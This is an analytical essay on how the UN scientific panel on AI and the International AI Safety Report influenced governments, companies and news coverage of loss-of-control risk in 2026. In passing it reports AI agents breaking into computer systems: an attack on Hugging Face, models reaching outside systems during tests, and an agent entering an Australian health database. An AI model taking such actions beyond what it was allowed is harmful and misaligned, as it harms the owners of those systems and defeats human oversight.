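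Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's debate in September, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The earlier count predates the release of ChatGPT, so most of the increase would probably have happened without any panel. Many of those speakers also talked about jobs, weapons or access to the technology. But days before the session opened, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. This claim went well beyond anything the panel wrote in July.

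On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, endorsed the concern most directly. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said, as Borenstein and Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). He promised to put AI safety at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency the next year.

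By "them", Miliband meant the heads of the AI companies. He told the council that the industry's own leaders were saying they could not be left to prevent disaster, and he took that as proof. The British minister had the findings of a report his own government had commissioned, but in this passage he relied on Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. His choice is understandable because a warning from people who profit from the product is more striking than one from a committee.

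Bengio, the panel's co-chair, hardly used its findings either when he spoke to the ambassadors. He argued from that summer's incidents and did not mention the July report. He was speaking for himself, and he also asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI, which the panel's mandate would not have let him recommend on its behalf.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, did not deny the danger but told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia's representative called human control over AI the first requirement for reducing risk but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Both governments accepted the topic but objected to an international remedy, much like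 opponents of climate policy who no longer dispute the science.

That week, the United States and China also reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Before the two presidents met, the US Treasury secretary had mentioned a possible system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents that affect national security. The agreement is a stronger sign than any speech that governments take the risk seriously. But neither country needed a panel to learn that AI agents had been breaking into computers.

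### How China received the reports

Chinese officials and academics have been more positive about the panel than American ones, though often for reasons unrelated to loss of control. In *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a long commentary from Fudan University, Chinese scholars praised the panel for moving the subject "from a competition of opinions to a consensus based on evidence". They also approved of its attention to poorer countries and to Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and said it had not simplistically treated AI as a threat.

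The Fudan commentary lists loss of control as just one of several problems that AI agents might cause, along with cyberattacks and unclear responsibility. It also raises a concern about legitimacy, noting that the panel's listed donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and a foundation, the Omidyar Network, and asking for more influence for the countries the work is supposed to help. The panel appears to have gained standing in China mainly because it is seen as a fair process, and the more alarming findings have benefited from being part of that process.

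Official statements follow the same pattern. A Chinese ambassador quoted by CCPIT, a trade promotion body, said countries should advance the panel and the Global Dialogue "to foster broad consensus". At the Security Council, Ambassador Fu Cong warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as open to international oversight within the UN framework. Supporting a UN body also suits a country that wants to limit American control of the technology, so these statements are only weak evidence that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI.

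### Companies

AI companies were warning about catastrophe before either body published a report. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, while the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio's team later assessed them as evidence, so at first the companies influenced the report rather than the other way around.

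The companies' leaders gave stronger warnings at the Security Council than either body has. Amodei said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman said that people could "lose control of the future to AI". In Borenstein and Peltz's account, neither man cites the panel to support his warning.

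Altman and Amodei asked for something closer to an assessor's work. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and quick systems for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. Amodei proposed ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify what they can do. The UN Panel had named missing safeguards and poor tests as central problems in July, so the two executives agreed with its findings, though they did not credit them.

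A company could praise the panel without changing its plans, but one that disputed it would have to explain the summer's incidents. The EU code was a harder test, since companies that signed it accepted duties that a regulator can check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the AI Act. It could object to the regulation without taking a position on whether loss of control was possible.

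### What headline writers did with the July report

Most people who heard about the UN Panel's report read a headline and perhaps a paragraph. The table compares four headlines with the closest statements by the panel or Bengio.

| Outlet | Headline | Closest statement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | "Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns" | The gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Kept "may" |
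| The Jerusalem Post | "UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science" | Science "cannot guarantee" that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" | Made science the victim |
| Engadget | "UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace of AI development" | AI is outpacing "governments' ability to adapt" | Left out catastrophe |
| Xinhua | "UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance" | The report covers seven domains, one of which includes governance | Left out every finding |

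The headline on Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) is fair to the panel's summary, but the opening sentence is less so. It attributes to the panel a warning that there are "no guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm". Xinhua's story shows that this wording comes from Bengio's quotation in the press release. The panel itself said that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Bengio's warning of catastrophe goes well beyond that statement, and he made it before any journalist was involved.

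The Jerusalem Post published the same Reuters story with the title *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, which mistakenly presents science as what AI could harm. Someone seems to have misread the phrase "science currently cannot guarantee". The headline above the article accurately says that AI is outpacing scientific understanding and government policy, but a search engine or shared link may show the incorrect title.

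The milder headlines are also selective. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026), written for the technology site Engadget, quotes the panel's remark that AI is "neither inherently good nor bad". A reader would learn that governments have a problem, but not how bad the panel thought it could become. None of the four headlines mentions that experts disagree about catastrophe, but editors are hardly to blame, because the panel itself had left the disagreement out in July.

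The September brief recorded the disagreement and left open whether AI could cause human extinction, but some editors then used the panel's name to argue against that concern. The Global Times headline on the brief's release translates as "UN experts refute AI 'doomsday theory'", and AFP's story also led with UN experts warning against apocalyptic rhetoric. Both relied on remarks by individual members rather than the brief. When a panel includes both worried and relaxed experts, newspapers can choose which to quote, and the panel's name lends authority to either view.

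### What the opponents did

The American government has mostly treated the reports as irrelevant. The January 2025 edition came out in time for the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In June 2026, a week before the UN Panel's first report, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, asked governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted him even with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

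Vance treated safety as a distraction in his speech. Nineteen months later, Kratsios acknowledged the worries about control and argued about what should follow from them, while his government was discussing incident notifications with China. American officials have still changed their wording a little, although Trump's remark shows that the change is neither complete nor coordinated.

Other sceptics contributed to the panels' work or criticised it. Narayanan and Kapoor contributed to the International AI Safety Report and kept arguing that AI is a normal technology. Lewis had attacked the idea of a panel in 2023, before one existed. Tucker and colleagues criticised the September brief in detail, disputing the panel's account of the danger without calling its members cranks. The panel would not have attracted such careful criticism if it had no standing.

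A change in LeCun's view would be more informative than a change in any official's. He has called worries about AI as an existential threat "complete B.S.", and he has the technical reputation to say so without losing his audience. If he began to call these worries reasonable, even while still thinking them mistaken, they would have gained credibility.

### Separating the panels from the events

The events of 2026 could explain much of this without any panel, since they would have given even a minister who had never heard of the UN Panel good reasons to worry. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the incidents that preceded the council's meeting. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests.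 On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

The panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack cannot have prompted the Security Council meeting, though the July report might have. The panel published the brief on 21 September, but a French diplomatic source had already said on 14 September that a meeting was likely, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU* (2026). The council had also discussed AI before, starting with a British-led meeting in July 2023, as Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) recounts.

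Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Bengio among the expected speakers at a council debate in September 2025. The General Assembly appointed the UN Panel five months later, so his invitation did not depend on it. He already chaired the International AI Safety Report, which may have helped him get invited, but so may his Turing Award.

The reports' own influence is easier to judge in periods without a major incident. In the months after the January 2025 edition, the report was cited in California, but Washington did not visibly change course. The 2026 edition received a respectful discussion in Delhi, and the United States withdrew its support. The Security Council meeting and the US–China deal both came after the summer's incidents. In this small sample, the reports alone have led to citations, but governments not already inclined to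 act have needed incidents to prompt them.

A researcher could test this better by reading all 194 General Assembly statements. Some speakers probably named the panel or used its distinctive ideas, such as the evidence dilemma, while others mentioned only the incidents or the company heads. Comparing these statements with the same countries' statements from 2025 would show which countries had started to talk about loss of control and what reason they gave. Interviewing the speechwriters would also help, since they may have relied on a report without naming it.

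The panels and the events may be complementary causes rather than rival ones. Bengio told the Security Council that many people suspected the companies' warnings of being "a marketing stunt", and replied that independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. An incident disclosed by the company responsible is easier to dismiss as advertising than one that outside scientists have examined. If the causes are complementary, the panel made the evidence harder to dismiss but would have had little to contribute without the incidents.

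That idea can also be tested, because the panel's brief concentrated on one attack and other incidents came to light in the same months. If legislators go on citing the Hugging Face case much more often than Anthropic's four, the panel's attention may be part of the reason. The comparison would be imperfect, since the Hugging Face attack was also the most dramatic, and a case can get political attention without a panel. The prime minister raised the Australian breach in public without waiting for any panel to examine it.
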